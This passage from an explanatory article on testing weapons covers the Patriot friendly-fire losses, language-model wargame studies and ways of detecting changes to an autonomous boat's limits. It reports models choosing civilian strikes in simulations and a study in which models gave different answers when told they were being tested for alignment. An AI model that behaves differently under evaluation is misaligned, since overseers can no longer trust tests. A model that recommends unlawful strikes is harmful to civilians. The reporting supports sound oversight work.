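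Simulation can provide that many trials cheaply, but testers then have to show that simulated spray causes software errors about as often as real spray does. The trials also have to be independent. If testers sail the same ten trawlers past the boat 300 times each in a calm bay, they will learn very little about how it responds to trawlers in general.

The largest problem is an enemy who adapts. The calculation assumes that the boat will meet the same mix of situations in war as in the trials. Suppose the software mistakes an attack craft for a fishing boat when a net hangs over the bow at a certain angle, which happens in one trial in 10,000. Testers would probably never see it. But once the enemy finds out, every attack craft will carry a net at that angle, and the software will fail almost every time.

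An enemy could also try the reverse and fit radar reflectors to fishing boats, so that the navy sinks them and takes the blame.

Testers can look for such tricks by paying a team to try to fool the software, which is probably the most useful kind of test for a weapon. But if the team finds nothing in a month, the testers can't calculate a failure rate from that, because nobody knows how the team's skill compares with the next enemy's.

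### The Patriot losses of 2003

Two friendly-fire losses during the invasion of Iraq show that a weapon can fail badly even when its software works as designed. The American Patriot air-defence system fires guided missiles at aircraft and other missiles, and its computer classifies what its radar detects. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 after the system classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

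The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the computer's criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were too broad. They were based on the many types of such missiles worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence at anything the computer classified this way.

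The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery was missing some of its communications equipment, so the crew didn't have a wider view of the air traffic. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

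In this case, someone might well have been able to prove that the software applied its criteria correctly. But the criteria were too broad for a sky with many friendly aircraft and almost none of the missiles they described. A test against simulated anti-radiation missiles wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because broad criteria do well on such a test.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 on Patriot's performance. It found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had worked poorly, that the batteries ran largely automatically, and that the army had trained their crews to trust the software. Such reliance on automation would have suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles during the campaign.

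Meanwhile, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over an area with some 60 Patriot batteries. The board reckoned that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to kill somebody. This is the same problem as in the strait, with far more traffic and even fewer real targets. The board recommended giving the operators more control.

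A person could have stopped the missile that hit the Tornado, but that did not help much because the crew got most of their information from the computer that had made the mistake.

### Testing language models on targeting decisions

Engineers could at least read Patriot's criteria and see that they were broad. A large language model's behaviour comes from training, so nobody can read its criteria in the same way. Armed forces are considering such models mainly as advisers that would suggest plans or targets to a commander's staff. The best evidence about how they might behave comes from simulations.

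*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, published in October 2025, tested three then-current models in an invented air conflict. In each run, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen of these were strikes: five on military targets, such as an airbase; five on "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as a bridge or a power station; and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Each model played 30 runs, 10 each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

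| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Strikes on the civilian targets would be unlawful. Many of the dual-use strikes might be lawful, depending on how the army was using the bridge and how many civilians would die. The differences between the models in civilian strikes were much clearer than any difference between the regions.

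Six countries taking three actions a turn for 14 turns can take up to 252 actions in a run. Even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in only about 1.4 per cent of its possible actions, but that was enough to produce a violation in two runs out of three.

The study also assigned every civilian and dual-use target an expected number of casualties, based on real attacks, from 5 for the bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test with a single question per model would have missed this increase.

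These results don't tell us how often a model would recommend an unlawful strike in a real headquarters. As the study acknowledges, a menu on which half the options are strikes may have encouraged the models to attack. The study also didn't compare the models with human officers playing the same game, and all three models are now old.

Tests published in 2026 have different designs, so they can't show how much newer models have improved on these figures. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and American military ethics rules. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 had the highest average score, 95.4 per cent. But in the simulation, GPT-4o struck civilian targets in about a third of its runs. The two tests may have used different versions of the model, but the contrast suggests that correctly answering questions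 about the rule on civilians is weak evidence that a model will follow it over 14 turns.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing conduct. The researchers asked nine models what to do in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law most often, in 92.0 per cent of the situations where a legal limit applied. The rate was 88.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro and 85.0 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most violations occurred because the models failed to identify that a legal limit applied, and the most common kind was disproportionate force.

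Small models did far worse, which matters because an uncrewed boat may have to run its software on board when the radio link fails. Llama-3.2-3B, running on a laptop, complied in 31.0 per cent of cases. Engineers often compress such models by storing their numbers less precisely, so that they run faster on cheap hardware. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B this way, compliance fell to 7.5 per cent, and the model still took 17 seconds on average to reach a decision.

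The exact scores are unreliable. Three models graded the answers using checklists written by military lawyers, and all three were also among the models tested. But the gap between 92 and 31 per cent is probably too large for biased grading to explain. Even the best-scoring model broke the law about once in every twelve opportunities. No legal review should accept that error rate in a weapon, though it might be tolerable in an adviser whose suggestions a lawyer checks.

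A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. When he added a sentence saying that he was testing their alignment with human values, every model gave a lower score, and the average fell from 20.7 to 7.3.

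The reasons behind the answers seemed to change too. Without the extra sentence, the chance of winning had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 of them.

Chupilkin's result undermines the rule of three in much the same way as an adapting enemy does. If a model can tell trials from real missions, 3,000 clean trials show only how it behaves in trials. Testers could reduce the problem by making some tests look exactly like ordinary work. Chupilkin partly suggests this when he recommends comparing open tests with less obvious ones. His figures don't carry over to choosing targets, because his question was about starting a war, and he doesn't claim that any model was trying to deceive him.

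A model may fail to follow its instructions, so an instruction forbidding an action is no substitute for a limit in the hardware.

### Who can loosen a limit after approval?

Any of several people could loosen a boat's limits after it has passed every test, and each would leave different evidence.

| Who | What they might change | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The length of a patrol or the number of shots | A log that the operator cannot edit |
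| Commander | The area, or how sure the software must be before it fires | Comparing the mission plan with the reviewer's conditions |
| Engineer or supplier | The software | A changed fingerprint, or different answers to old tests |
| Defence ministry | The policy on human control | Publication or a leak |
| Enemy | The software or the satellite signal | A separate sensor or a check by a separate chip |

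A software fingerprint is a short code calculated from a whole program. Changing even one character of the program changes the fingerprint. The reviewer can record the fingerprint of the version she approved, and a separate chip on the boat can block power to the gun if the installed version has a different one. The main software shouldn't do this check, because an altered program could report the approved fingerprint.

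This doesn't work for settings that have to change between missions, such as the area and the target profile. If a commander lowers the software's firing threshold from 95 to 80 per cent confidence, she may change whom the boat shoots as much as a new program would. The change affects how the weapon selects its targets, so by the ICRC's standard it seems to need a new review. A navy could avoid a new review for every mission by having the reviewer approve a range for each setting. The separate chip could then reject anything outside the range unless two people had signed for it.

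Logs help show who changed a setting and, if a prosecutor later investigates, what a commander knew. But the log has to reach the shore before the boat explodes or sinks.

The Pentagon's new software rules, in force since 8 September 2026, would help investigators trace some changes. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Developers must also record which models, versions and important datasets they used to generate or test software. These records would be most useful if the navy also kept a secret set of old test pictures and ran every new version on them. The navy would then notice if the update that made ferries safer had put fishermen at greater risk.

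The boat's behaviour is another clue. In the strait, the software should flag about 29 boats a day, and chance alone would rarely push this above 45. If it flags 60 a day for a week, somebody may have lowered the threshold, or the fishing season may have opened. An analyst would have to check.

A ministry can loosen a limit without changing the boat. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without telling the public, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report. The new version describes a current practice in which humans initiate actions, and future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". On the patrol boat, this would resemble replacing the approval rule with a veto rule.

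The department responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This may well be true today, since the passage is about the future. But the public learned of the change only because reporters saw the document. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the same story, adds that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. A reviewer who approved a boat expecting the old policy to apply might have to review it again, even if its software still had the same fingerprint.

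Other countries have much less evidence. Article 36 doesn't give them a right to inspect a weapon or see the review, and a navy has good reasons to keep its fingerprints, settings and logs secret. Other countries would mostly have to watch what the boats do. A neighbouring navy would notice if boats that used to turn back at a certain line started to cross it, but it couldn't tell whether a commander had moved the line, an update had gone wrong or somebody was transmitting false satellite signals.
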